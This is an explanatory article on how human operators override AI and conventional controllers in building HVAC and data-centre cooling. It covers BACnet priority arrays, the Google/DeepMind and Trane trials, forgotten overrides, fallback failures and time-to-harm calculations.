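# Human override of AI-controlled building systems: when intervention works and when it comes too late

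## How does an automated building work, and where can a person step in?

Building automation uses sensors, software and motorised equipment to run a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and door access. In a large building, the network of sensors, controllers and operator screens is called a building automation system (BAS), though many firms call it a building management system. Some owners now add an AI controller, which is software that uses a learned model to select settings or equipment commands. Vendors commonly promise that an operator can override this software at any time, meaning that a human command can replace or stop the automatic one.

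That promise concerns commands, but the building's air, water and machinery take time to respond, so an operator who cancels a bad command may find the room already too hot. How much the override achieves depends on physics, staffing and design. There is little direct evidence, because few researchers have studied operators taking over from AI controllers in working buildings. Most of what people know comes from conventional building automation, data centres, process plants, aviation and power grids.

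### One command, from sensor to room

In a hypothetical but typical case, a wall sensor on an office floor reads 25.5 °C on a hot afternoon. The AI controller, running on a server in the basement or in a distant data centre, combines that reading with the weather forecast and the electricity price, and calculates that the air handler should supply air at 14 °C instead of 16 °C. It then writes 14 °C into the BAS as a setpoint, the target value for a local control loop.

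The control loop is old technology. A small controller beside the air handler compares the temperature in the duct with the target. It opens a chilled-water valve in proportion to the gap, plus an amount that grows for as long as the gap persists. The valve command is u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt, where e is the gap and Kp and Ki are constants tuned by an engineer. The chilled water cools the coil, the fan blows cooler air, and some time later the room temperature falls. The wall sensor then reports the new temperature, and the loop repeats.

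Field trials used the same arrangement. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four Californian projects from 2022 to 2025, ranging from one house to a university campus with a 5,000-ton chiller plant. In all four, the new software sat above the existing controls and sent them setpoints. It used model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts the building's behaviour with a mathematical model, finds the cheapest plan that keeps people comfortable, and carries out the first step before planning again. Engineers can write the model from physics or fit it to the building's data, so MPC is a borderline case of AI. It occupies the same layer, though, and the team rates it the most mature of the advanced methods.

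AI can also control equipment at a lower level. In some field tests, reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, has switched equipment on and off and set fan speeds directly. *A generic framework and strategies for integrating AI into building automation systems* (2025) put AI models into control stations at the BAS's field level, the layer nearest the equipment, in a test that used real control hardware but a simulated cooling system. If someone removes a controller that only writes setpoints, the ordinary loops beneath it keep running with whatever targets they have. When the AI sits lower, less remains beneath it to serve as a fallback, the simpler control mode the system returns to.

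Interlocks are the lowest layer of control. They are independent devices or logic designed to block or force an action regardless of what the operator or the software commands, which is occasionally inconvenient. For example, a pressure switch stops a chiller before it damages itself, and a thermostat shuts down a fan when a water coil is about to freeze.

The Californian house shows why engineers want a fast controller beneath the planning layer. Its MPC layer looked 24 hours ahead at electricity prices. Beneath it, a rule-based controller checked the current several times a second and cut the flexible loads before the electrical panel reached its limit, which neither the MPC layer nor the householder could have done in time. Because this controller was software, the panel's circuit breaker remained the true interlock.

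Automated controls run day and night, but the people who can step in are usually there for only part of that time. A hospital may keep engineers on site around the clock. An office tower may have a resident engineer during the day and a contractor on call after that, and a retail chain may rely on one remote operations centre to monitor all its branches. Many smaller buildings have nobody on duty overnight. A remote operator can change a setpoint in seconds but cannot free a stuck damper. *AI-Optimized Building Controls*, a project page from the US standards institute NIST, notes a workforce shortage in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), the trade that handles such repairs, and presents AI partly as a way to cope with it.

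### Four places to intervene

A person can change the outcome at four points along this chain: by setting limits in advance, approving an action before it happens, interrupting it while it is under way, or repairing the situation afterwards.

Setting limits is the easiest way for a person to step in, because it can be done once, in advance and without time pressure. For example, an operator can specify that supply air never falls below 12 °C or that at least one chiller always runs. How firmly such a limit holds depends on where it is implemented. An MPC planner minimises the cost of energy over the coming hours subject to the condition that every room stays between a minimum and a maximum temperature. It rejects any plan that it predicts will break this condition, but if its model of the building is poor, a room can still go outside the range. Conditions of this kind are hard to build into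 most reinforcement learning. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found that researchers typically subtract a penalty instead, so that the reward is roughly minus the energy cost, minus some weight times the size of the violation. If electricity becomes expensive enough, the best policy under this reward is to accept the penalty and let the room get hot, even though the software is working as designed. Limits that matter therefore belong in the BAS or in an interlock, below the AI.

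If a command requires approval, it doesn't reach the equipment until a person agrees. Approval takes the approver's time for every action, and it suits only actions that can wait. It also doesn't protect against problems the approver fails to notice.

Most people think of an override as an interruption, in which the operator overwrites the setpoint, puts the valve in manual, or walks to the plant room. At the 60,000-square-foot office building in the Californian trials, staff closed the outside-air dampers by hand during the 2024 wildfires to keep smoke out. The MPC software had no provision for this, so the researchers quickly wrote a "smoke mode" that planned the cooling without fresh air. Pritoni and colleagues list the episode in their results as an automatic response, but their narrative, which is the better guide, shows that people both closed the dampers and adapted the software. "Automatic"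 is a better description of what happened when compressors failed in two of the building's four rooftop units and, by their account, the controller shifted to night-time ventilation by itself.

Recovery is everything that remains once the effect has occurred: restarting machines, moving people out, throwing away spoiled stock.

An example shows how the last two points differ from the first two. Suppose an AI controller acts on a faulty sensor reading and switches off the cooling plant of a building that contains a server room. Ten minutes later, an engineer spots the mistake and cancels the command. By then the chilled water has warmed and the server room has been gaining heat, and the chiller has to go through its start-up sequence before it cools anything. If a server has already shut down from overheating, it stays off. The heat and the server shutdown are released consequences, which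 are physical effects, under way or complete, that withdrawing the command does not by itself undo. How bad they are depends on the time to harm, the interval before damage or injury occurs if no person or system intervenes. A rule that the last chiller must never stop would have blocked the command without any downside. An approver who doubted the sensor might also have caught the mistake.

### Advice, approval and autonomous operation

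Advisory software recommends an action and leaves a person to take it. Approval-based software prepares a command and sends it once a person agrees. Both keep a human in the loop, meaning that nothing happens until someone acts. Autonomous software sends commands without anyone's consent, and a person who is watching and can step in is said to be on the loop. This requires someone to be watching, so if a building runs itself overnight and sends alarms to a phone, there is no human on the loop until someone picks up the phone.

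The word "autonomous" also covers decisions with very different risks. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sorted them on a four-level scale. At the first level, the model recommends and a human decides. At the second, a human reviews the model's output, such as a report or a set of parameters, before it is used. The third and fourth levels are both autonomous. The third covers lower-risk decisions about comfort setpoints, and the fourth covers higher-risk decisions about equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation and boiler shutdown. Only four of the 66 studies placed a model at the third level, and none placed one at the fourth.

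Matching a system's autonomy to the stakes of each action is better than using a single "auto" switch, since stopping a chiller is riskier than adjusting a thermostat slightly. The risk also depends on the building. Changing a temperature setpoint is low-risk in an office but not in an operating theatre or a vaccine store.

The reviewers interpret the empty fourth level as restraint by the researchers, and technical limits also favor restraint. Language-model agents took seconds to minutes per cycle, while a control loop allows seconds or less. The control prototypes also had no formal layer of constraints between the model's output and the equipment. The missing constraints are more worrying than the delay because faster computers will not supply them.

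### What AI controllers do in buildings in 2026

Vendors describe a good deal of autonomy. In October 2026 Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, a platform of AI agents and building simulations. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. The applications listed in the announcement are more modest: sorting alarms, predicting equipment faults, and simulating changes so that operators can judge them. Honeywell was still piloting the product at six sites, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and two of its own campuses. Honeywell next announced a control-room platform that uses the same AI to inform operators' actions, and put off a software framework for "increasingly autonomous" buildings until early 2027, according to Climate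 Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026). Delphine Clément of Siemens, a competitor, wrote in Commercial Observer's *How to Turn Facilities Managers Into Advocates for Autonomous Buildings* that most organisations prefer to keep supervisory control even where full automation is possible. She gives no figures, but the concession is notable because Siemens sells automation.

In documented operation, AI appears to play an even more modest role. In Messe Frankfurt's *When Buildings Learn, and Humans Decide* (2026), the architect Sila Egridere reviewed public records on five well-known sites: Schiphol airport, Marina Bay Sands and the Punggol Digital District in Singapore, an office building in Berlin, and the Cleveland Clinic hospital in Abu Dhabi. She found digital systems that monitor, inform and help staff plan, but no documents describing AI controlling a building by itself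 at any of the five. At Schiphol and the hospital, people take over when conditions depart from the plan, as in overcrowding or a clinical emergency. Public documents are weak evidence here, since owners have little reason to publish control logic. Still, these are showcase projects, and their owners would probably mention autonomy if they had it.

James McHale, who heads the market analyst Memoori, said in Messe Frankfurt's *AI in Commercial Buildings 2026* (2026) that as of early 2026 there was no confirmed evidence anywhere of autonomous control across several building systems in everyday use. Autonomous control of a single system does exist. Google has let software run the cooling in its data centres, and the Canadian landlord Cadillac Fairview has used what it calls an autonomous HVAC system across 9.5 million square feet of offices since 2023, according to Storeys, a Canadian property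 outlet. The reported benefits come from the company's own press release, and Storeys did not describe which commands the system may issue alone or how often staff step in.

The research record is much smaller but better documented. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on predictive and learning control of HVAC and found that only 4% concerned field demonstrations. Of the commercial-building tests they reviewed, 71% controlled only part of a building, and nearly half of the tests with a reported duration lasted less than a week. Neubauer and colleagues found no sustained operational deployment of language models. In the fullest trial, a model issued setpoints in a real office for about seven and a half weeks in total. These counts understate actual use by an unknown amount because few commercial installations are described in journals.

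In the Californian trials, dropped internet connections and restarted servers repeatedly cut off the data the software used to calculate setpoints. Even where the software acted alone, it therefore needed constant monitoring by experts as well as watchdog programs. Pritoni and colleagues call this reliance on experts the "PhD-in-the-loop" problem. The engineer who takes over the system after the researchers leave has different training and is often new to this kind of control.

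Nobody appears to have published an independent count of the buildings in which an AI controller commands equipment, though there are figures for related measures. NIST reports building automation systems in 60% of US commercial buildings above 50,000 square feet and in 13% of smaller ones. These figures set only a rough limit on where a supervisory AI could be used, because one of the Californian projects managed small buildings through their thermostats. ASHB's *2025 Smart Building Trends & Technology Adoption* (2025), a survey of 308 people who own or run buildings in the United States and Canada, puts the share with such a system at 78%. But the Association for Smarter Homes & Buildings and its member companies paid for the survey, and the sample leans towards newer buildings. Its 62% figure for AI in energy optimisation combines deployed and planned uses. Its finding on HVAC, the system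 most often equipped with smart features, is more informative. Most HVAC is still limited to monitoring or conventional automation, with little self-learning control.

*AI in CRE* (2026), from BOMA Canada, the association of Canadian building owners and managers, reports AI-powered solutions in 23% of the buildings in an average portfolio. This figure is weak evidence because it rests on only 35 responses, which ranged from 0% to 100%, and covers any use of AI, so a building with a leasing chatbot could count. One respondent complained that the building management products sold to them as AI or machine learning were neither, and "failed to learn from the buildings".

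## What happens when an operator overrides an AI controller?

When an operator overrides an AI controller, the building automation system has commands from both for the same setpoint or valve and needs a rule for choosing between them. In many large buildings, that rule comes from BACnet, a communication standard that lets controllers, operator screens and outside software from different makers exchange data. The rule is older than AI controllers and treats their commands like those from any other program.

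### Sixteen levels of command

A BACnet point that accepts competing commands, such as the signal to a valve, has a list of sixteen slots called a priority array. Each person or program writes to one slot, and the equipment follows the occupied slot with the highest priority, level 1 being the highest. To release a command, the sender writes an empty value (NULL) to the same slot, and the next occupied slot takes effect. If all sixteen are empty, the point uses a preset value called Relinquish_Default, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains.

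Some priority levels have fixed meanings. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* assigns level 1 to manual life safety, and Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* assigns level 8 to the manual operator, with most of the lower-priority levels free for other uses. An AI controller belongs at a lower priority than level 8 so that an operator can override it.

Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) ranks critical equipment control, minimum on/off times and heavy equipment delays above the operator's commands. If an operator overrides the AI and orders a chiller to stop two minutes after it started, a minimum-run command can keep the chiller going for a while to protect the compressor.

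Suppose an AI controller writes a chilled-water setpoint at level 12, which takes priority over the building's ordinary rules at level 16. On a humid afternoon, it raises the setpoint from 7 °C to 9 °C to save energy. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so the meeting rooms become muggy and an operator enters 6 °C at level 8.

| Time | Level 8 (operator) | Level 12 (AI) | Level 16 (ordinary rules) | Setpoint in force |
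|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | empty | 9 °C | 7 °C | 9 °C |
| 14:10, override | 6 °C | 9 °C | 7 °C | 6 °C |
| 17:00 | 6 °C | 10 °C | 7 °C | 6 °C |
| 17:05, if released | empty | 10 °C | 7 °C | 10 °C |
| January, if forgotten | 6 °C | 11 °C | 7 °C | 6 °C |

The AI controller keeps writing to level 12 all afternoon, without effect. When the operator releases the override, the setpoint goes to 10 °C, the controller's latest choice, although the operator may have expected the old 9 °C or the ordinary 7 °C. To put the building back on its ordinary rules, someone must also clear level 12. If the operator goes home without releasing the override, the setpoint stays at 6 °C until a person or program removes that value, because overrides in the basic scheme don't expire.

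### Switches outside the software

An operator can also bypass the BAS with the hand-off-auto switch that many fans and pumps have on the motor's control panel. In Auto, the motor follows the BAS. In Off, it stops, and in Hand, it runs regardless of what the software commands. The switch still works when the network is down, but it leaves no entry in the priority array. Unless an electrician has wired the switch to report its position to the BAS, the screen may show a fan as commanded off while it is running, and the AI controller will go on calculating as if its commands had worked. Someone also has to walk back to the panel to undo the override.

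Firefighters have a stronger override. *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations requires a panel in buildings that use fans and dampers to extract smoke or keep it out of stairwells. The panel must have an on-auto-off switch for each fan and an open-auto-close switch for each damper, though complex systems may group them. A command from this panel overrides every other control point in the building until a firefighter returns the switch to Auto. Coloured lamps on the panel must show the actual state of each device, so that the firefighter can see whether a fan has responded.

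The Massachusetts code lets this panel override even some interlocks, including freeze-protection thermostats, duct smoke detectors and high-temperature cutouts. This is reasonable, since a burst coil matters less than smoke in a staircase. Massachusetts exempts only the power disconnects that the electrical code requires from override, whereas *Firefighter Smoke Control Station*, a technical guide, exempts any control that protects against electrical overload, provides for personal safety or prevents major system damage.

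### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Google's data centres provide one of the few documented cases of an AI controller with a human override. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its sister AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and carried out. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether similar energy savings were possible without the manual work, and Google let the software issue the commands itself.

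The complaint about workload is understandable, because a system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, but it is a poor reason to conclude that approval is unnecessary. A better guide would be how often operators correctly rejected a recommendation, which Gamble and Gao do not report.

Every five minutes, the new system sent readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked its choice against safety limits the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI violated a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control then passed smoothly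 to the site's ordinary rules to prevent sudden changes.

Gamble and Gao report a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency at launch, rising to about 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the AI with each site's past performance, without a parallel control group. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often operators left AI mode or how the cooling behaved when they did.

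### The trials with Trane

DeepMind and Google next tried a similar algorithm in ordinary buildings with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a chiller plant serving several university buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

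Every five minutes, the software read 50 measurements and selected values for 12 settings, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps running. It first generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied fixed rules about the settings. For each combination, ten neural networks then forecast the next 15 minutes of the plant's energy use and of 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building.

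For each of these 24 quantities, let μ be the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and u the upper limit. The software kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where α determines how cautious the filter is. Lower limits work the same way in reverse. The team set α to 1. If the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), a combination with a predicted peak of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.3 °F passes, because the sum is 44.9 °F. With a standard deviation of 0.6 °F, the sum is 45.2 °F and the software rejects it. From the combinations that passed, it normally selected the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for uncertainty.

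One standard deviation is a thin margin. Even if σ matched the true prediction error and the errors followed a bell curve, a combination right at the edge of the filter would break its limit about one time in six. But σ only measures how much the ten networks' predictions differ. The networks were all trained on the same data, so if a faulty sensor has skewed their predictions in the same way, σ will be small and the filter will let a bad action through.

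The filter also covered only the next 15 minutes. To protect the chillers, the plant could switch them on or off at most once every two hours, so stopping one safely required predicting cooling demand for the next two hours. The team replaced the neural networks with written rules for this decision.

Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and AI commands took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. The building system checked each command for safety and could change it before passing it to the equipment. If the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or failed to produce an action, control returned automatically to the rule-based controller. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could also end AI control manually if the AI's recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to resume it.

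To use this power well, an operator would have needed to understand why some commands looked odd. In about one step in twenty, or 14 times a day, the software tried a promising action with uncertain effects in order to collect data. It also learned to correct for badly calibrated sensors. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so the software set that chiller to 47 °F although the limit for the supply was 45 °F. An operator might reasonably have overridden this as a mistake, but the supply water was within its limit and the override would only have wasted energy.

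### What the trials found

The team alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rules for three months at each site, and compared energy use only during hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The comparison was fairly tough because engineers had tuned the rules before the trial. But the trials took place between seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, so the savings might have been smaller in peak summer.

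The team also discarded the data from the first two hours after each handover, so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other. They chose the two-hour margin rather than measuring how long the effects lasted, but it reflects how a plant keeps responding to old commands after a new controller takes over. An operator who overrides the AI has to deal with the same leftover effects. Daily alternation must have produced dozens of planned handovers at each site, but the paper does not describe how the plants behaved during them.

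In results from one of the two sites, the AI stayed within its limits "most of the time", about as often as Trane's rules did. Getting this result took a good deal of human work. The team and Trane loosened some limits that were so tight that both controllers broke them. Other limits conflicted, so that no combination survived the filters. Several times, the engineers found that a limit barred the AI from something Trane's rules had done, and they relaxed it. Luo and colleagues say they could not measure how much each of their adjustments contributed.

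Setting limits in advance is difficult. The facility managers could recognise a violation, but they had never had to write down every limit in mathematical form. The final list contained 59 rules for the settings and 24 for their effects, and it needed corrections while the plant was running.

### How an override can fail

If an AI controller runs in the cloud and the network link fails, its last setpoint can stay in the priority array and continue to control the plant. Connections failed repeatedly in Pritoni and colleagues' Californian trials, so such failures are an ordinary event. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal confirming that the link works. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, recommend sending one at each step and programming the BAS to return to its own rules when the signal stops. They base this on 44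 buildings where analytics software, mostly conventional, sent commands to the BAS. A heartbeat doesn't restore a remote operator's ability to override when the link fails, so the operator depends on someone at the site.

Two systems can also write to the same point. BACnet's outputs to equipment always have a priority array, but according to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, stored values have one only if the manufacturer chose to provide it. Setpoints are often stored values. Without an array, the latest command replaces the one before. An operator may enter a new setpoint, see it on the screen and walk away, only for the AI controller to replace it within five minutes.

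An array doesn't fully solve this problem, because two programs can share a level by accident. A command that doesn't specify a level goes to level 16. Schneider Electric (2020) also gives 16 as the default for ordinary commands in one widely used product, so an AI controller and a schedule could easily overwrite each other at that level. Equipment can also ignore commands. One old controller in Granderson and colleagues' buildings ignored the software's commands, perhaps because the manufacturer had disabled low-priority ones to reduce wear on a memory chip.

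An override is less likely to solve problems caused by faulty or stale sensor data, because the fallback may rely on the same sensor. In the Trane trials, the software filled short gaps in the data with a sensor's most recent reading, which is sensible for a few minutes but becomes dangerous if the gap lasts much longer. Its automatic checks caught many data problems, but the team found others only by watching closely or after the building system had ended AI control.

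Sensor problems are common in conventional buildings as well. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected reports from fault-detection software on 3,660 air handlers. On an average day, the software reported a fault on 40% of them, and faults in supply-air temperature sensors were common and persistent. Some of these reports may be false alarms, but an operator who switches from AI to ordinary rules because the temperature looks wrong should still check the sensor first.

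Switching between manual and automatic control can also disturb the plant, because the local control loop adds up temperature errors over time. Suppose an operator holds a chilled-water valve at 30% for an hour while the supply air stays 2 °C too warm. If the loop keeps adding up the error during that hour, with an integral gain (Ki) of 0.5 percentage points per degree-minute, its integral term grows by 0.5 × 2 × 60 = 60 percentage points. When the operator returns the valve to automatic control, it swings almost fully open and the air becomes too cold. Engineers prevent this by making the loop track the valve's manual position, so that automatic control resumes from there.

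Finally, the fallback may not work. In August 2019, a conventional control system failed at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Tokyo, causing several redundant cooling systems to fail too. Servers began to overheat and shut down at 8:36 pm Pacific time, and the chillers came back at 11:21 pm, according to the company's statement in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. Tech Monitor reports that staff could see little of the cooling system's condition and had to inspect and reset the equipment by hand. The control system's failover mode had triggered a bug that caused the failure, and AWS then disabled that mode.

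The fallback rules are also software, and a fault in them can go unnoticed until they take over. In the Trane trials the rules ran the plant every other day, so any serious fault would probably have appeared quickly. After two years of uninterrupted AI control, operators would have no recent evidence that the rules still worked. The building might have changed since anyone last tuned them, and the operators might be out of practice.

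### Overrides that nobody removes

Some overrides fail because people forget to reverse them. In Buildings' *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?*, a controls specialist gives the example of a facility manager who widens a temperature range after a complaint about a hot room and forgets to change it back. Steven Calabrese, a controls contractor, wrote in *Operator Error* (2014) that people in his trade often find systems at least partly overridden, with equipment switched off or forced on regardless of how the designers meant it to run.

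It is harder to say how common forgotten overrides are. *Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning* (Katipamula and Fernandez, 2020), which draws on work in 151 buildings, lists removing manual overrides as one of 147 possible corrections. Crowe and colleagues' much larger dataset doesn't settle the question because it groups faults by the affected component, so a forgotten override on a cooling valve could appear as an abnormal air temperature.

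A power outage at a site with a chiller plant provided one estimate of how much energy overrides waste. The outage reset all the systems and cleared the old overrides. Afterwards, the cooling load fell by 6% and energy use in the buildings fell by 8% to 25%, according to utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency*. The company adjusted these figures for the weather, but it had helped optimise the plant and has an interest in the result. The outage also reset much else besides the overrides, so clearing them may explain only part of the drop.

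A forgotten override can also make a room less comfortable. In one of Granderson and colleagues' field tests, a chilled-water valve was already fully open and still not cooling the air enough. Shortly after 2 pm, an override partly closed it, which made the problem worse. The override stayed in place until about 9 am the next day, when an operator authorised its release after the software had diagnosed it. The valve then reopened fully and the air cooled. An AI controller at level 12 could not have applied the right valve position during the override, even if it had calculated it.

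In the system described in *Controlling BACnet priority levels*, an operator screen warns of overrides with an icon that turns orange when a point has a command at level 8 or higher, but this only helps if someone opens that screen. Granderson and colleagues suggest that software should search the priority arrays for overrides older than a set threshold, and that staff should decide whether to release them. Leaving that decision to staff makes sense because the priority array stores the command but not the reason for it. For example, a technician may have forced a valve shut months ago because a pipe beyond it leaks.

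## How long do operators have before an override is too late?

To be in time, an override has to take physical effect before damage or injury occurs. The response time runs from the start of the fault to that physical effect, and it must be shorter than the time to harm:

detect + notice + diagnose + decide + act + plant response < time to harm

The sensors and software first have to register the problem. A person then has to notice the signal, work out what is wrong, choose a remedy and carry it out. After that, the chillers, fans or pumps need time to respond.

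A faster button shortens only the time an operator takes to act, which may already be a few seconds. Suppose a server room overheats ten minutes after its chillers stop, and the chillers need 12 minutes to restart. An operator who presses the right button the moment the chillers stop is still two minutes late. The restart time is realistic. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, uses the same 12 minutes in its main example.

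Slow detection can also reduce the time operators have to intervene. In live facilities, a learning controller may receive data as rarely as once an hour (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*). A fault that starts just after one reading won't appear in the controller's data until the next, so fault detection shouldn't depend on that data alone. An alarm that is slow to reach anyone adds to the delay.

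### How process engineers measure the time available

Engineers who design chemical plants and refineries apply a similar test, and they call the available time the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not operate.

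In practice, engineers often start the clock later. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start it when the process reaches the alarm setting:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) measures process safety time from the reading that triggers an automatic safety function, because it may be impossible to tell when the original fault began. The competing definitions cause confusion. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee behind the main process-safety standard said that people often misuse the term and that the committee was drafting a new one, "maximum equipment response time", for what the equipment has to achieve.

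Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a distillation unit at a petrochemical plant. In one, they closed the refrigerant valve on a condenser, and the gas leaving a compressor began to warm from its normal 62 °C. The alarm was set at 80 °C and the design limit was 120 °C. They cite an industry guideline that allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. To leave even 20 minutes between the alarm and the design limit, the gas would have had to warm by no more than 2 °C a minute on average, but it warmed faster. The other two faults, a rise in pressure and a fall in liquid level, also left well under 20 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm that relies on an operator to respond could not count as an independent layer of protection against any of the three faults.

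Engineers also leave a margin, commonly by limiting the response of an automatic safety function to half of the process safety time. Dearden considers this rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how equipment ages. Valves stick and sensors foul, so a function that takes four minutes when new may take five some years later. He calculates that the 50% rule allows for a response that slows by about 7% a year for ten years. For clean valves and sensors, he suggests assuming 2% a year, which would let designers use about 80% of the available time. Dampers and water valves in buildings also stick, so a response time measured at handover will probably be too low a decade later.

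### How fast does a room warm up?

A simple model gives a rough time to harm for a room that has lost its cooling. It treats the room and everything in it as a single lump at one temperature, T. Let C be the heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm the lump by one kelvin (K), the same step as one degree Celsius. People, machines and sunlight add heat at a rate P, and the room loses heat to its surroundings at a rate H for each degree of difference from the outside temperature, Tout. The energy balance is

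C · dT/dt = P − H(T − Tout).

If nothing changes, the temperature settles where the heat gained equals the heat lost, at T∞ = Tout + P/H. Writing τ for C/H, the equation becomes

dT/dt = (T∞ − T)/τ,

and a room that starts at T0 follows

T(t) = T∞ − (T∞ − T0)·e^(−t/τ).

The time constant τ is the time in which the room covers about 63% of the distance to its final temperature. Setting T(t) equal to a limit and solving for t gives the time available:

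t = τ ln((T∞ − T0)/(T∞ − Tlimit)).

If the limit is above T∞, the room never reaches it. If T∞ is far above the limit, as in a hall full of servers, heat losses hardly matter in the first minutes. The temperature then rises at a nearly constant rate of P/C, so the time available is C × (permitted rise) ÷ P.

The three cases below use assumed figures to illustrate the range, and do not describe real buildings.

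| Illustrative case | Warming at the start | Time to limit | Warming in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with τ = 10 h, drifting from 23 °C towards 35 °C; limit 27 °C | 1.2 K an hour | about 4 hours | 0.3 K |
| 1 MW data hall with a heat capacity of 50 MJ/K; limit 8 K above normal | 1.2 K a minute | 6 min 40 s | 18 K |
| 100 kW liquid-cooled rack holding 50 kg of water, flow stopped; limit 20 K above normal | 29 K a minute | 42 seconds | far beyond the limit |

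The formula gives 10 × ln(12/8), or 4.05 hours, for the office. The data hall warms by 0.02 K a second, which is one million watts divided by 50 million joules per kelvin. The water in the rack takes about 209 kJ to warm by one kelvin, so 100 kW warms it by roughly half a kelvin every second.

Suppose the whole response, including the time the plant takes to react, lasts 15 minutes. In the office, this is easily fast enough if someone notices the fault early. If the first sign is an alarm at 26 °C, almost three hours have passed and about 70 minutes remain. In the data hall, the temperature passes the limit before the response is half over. If the hall's chillers take 12 minutes to restart, restarting them can't keep the temperature below the limit, even if the operator acts immediately.

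In the rack, a 15-minute response is about 20 times too slow. Limiting the average temperature rise to 20 K for that long would take more than a tonne of water. The calculation excludes the metal, which absorbs some heat and adds a few seconds. But when the flow stops, the water next to the chips heats up first, so the chips could overheat before the average has risen by 20 K. Only an automatic response, such as starting a standby pump or cutting computing power, is fast enough.

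### Do real data centres warm this fast?

The data-hall figure is in the right range. In February 2008, all seven chillers shut down at the main site of Hosting365, an Irish hosting company. The temperature rose by about 2 °C a minute, and parts of the hall exceeded 40 °C within 15 minutes, according to Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008). Staff took ten minutes to trace the failure to a short circuit in a fan coil, which had blown a fuse that the other chillers depended on. They had the chillers back within 20 minutes. By most standards this was quick, but servers had already begun to shut down, and staff had switched off the rest to protect them.

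Operators would have had more time in one laboratory test. In 2018, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues ran 242 servers at full load in an enclosed aisle supplied with air at 15 °C, then stopped the cooling unit's blower. The air entering the servers took about 46 minutes to reach an average close to 32 °C, warming by roughly 0.4 K a minute, before they restored the blower. However, the servers drew only 88 kW in a room of 215 m², and they could pull cool air from the space under the raised floor. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, a room with 400 kW in about 107 m², roughly nine times the heat per square metre, became unacceptably hot everywhere after about five minutes.

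The simulations by Lin and colleagues also show that the single-lump model is too optimistic about how slowly a room warms at first. Heat from the servers goes into the air first, and the walls, racks and machines absorb their share more slowly. In the 400 kW room, the average air temperature rose from 28.4 °C to 34.7 °C in the first minute, but only to 37.3 °C by the fifth. Lin and colleagues put the maximum rate of warming at 5 °C a minute or more. Their main example, a larger hall, also had 400 kW of servers, and its dimensions imply that the air alone would warm by about 7 °C a minute. The single-lump model is better at estimating the first ten minutes as a whole than the first thirty seconds. In *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure*, Sundaralingam, Joshi and colleagues applied the same kind of estimate to a real chiller pump failure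 that nobody had tried to control.

The evidence on liquid cooling is mostly engineering judgement. According to a slide from ARPA-E's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), part of a US government programme on data-centre cooling, data centres can tolerate cooling failures for minutes rather than seconds. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, from the engineering consultancy Cundall, warns that water temperatures in high-density halls rise within seconds of an interruption, and that liquid cooling tends to leave less margin for this rise. The 42-second rack is consistent with this warning but doesn't confirm it. Measurements of real racks with the flow stopped would be much more useful.

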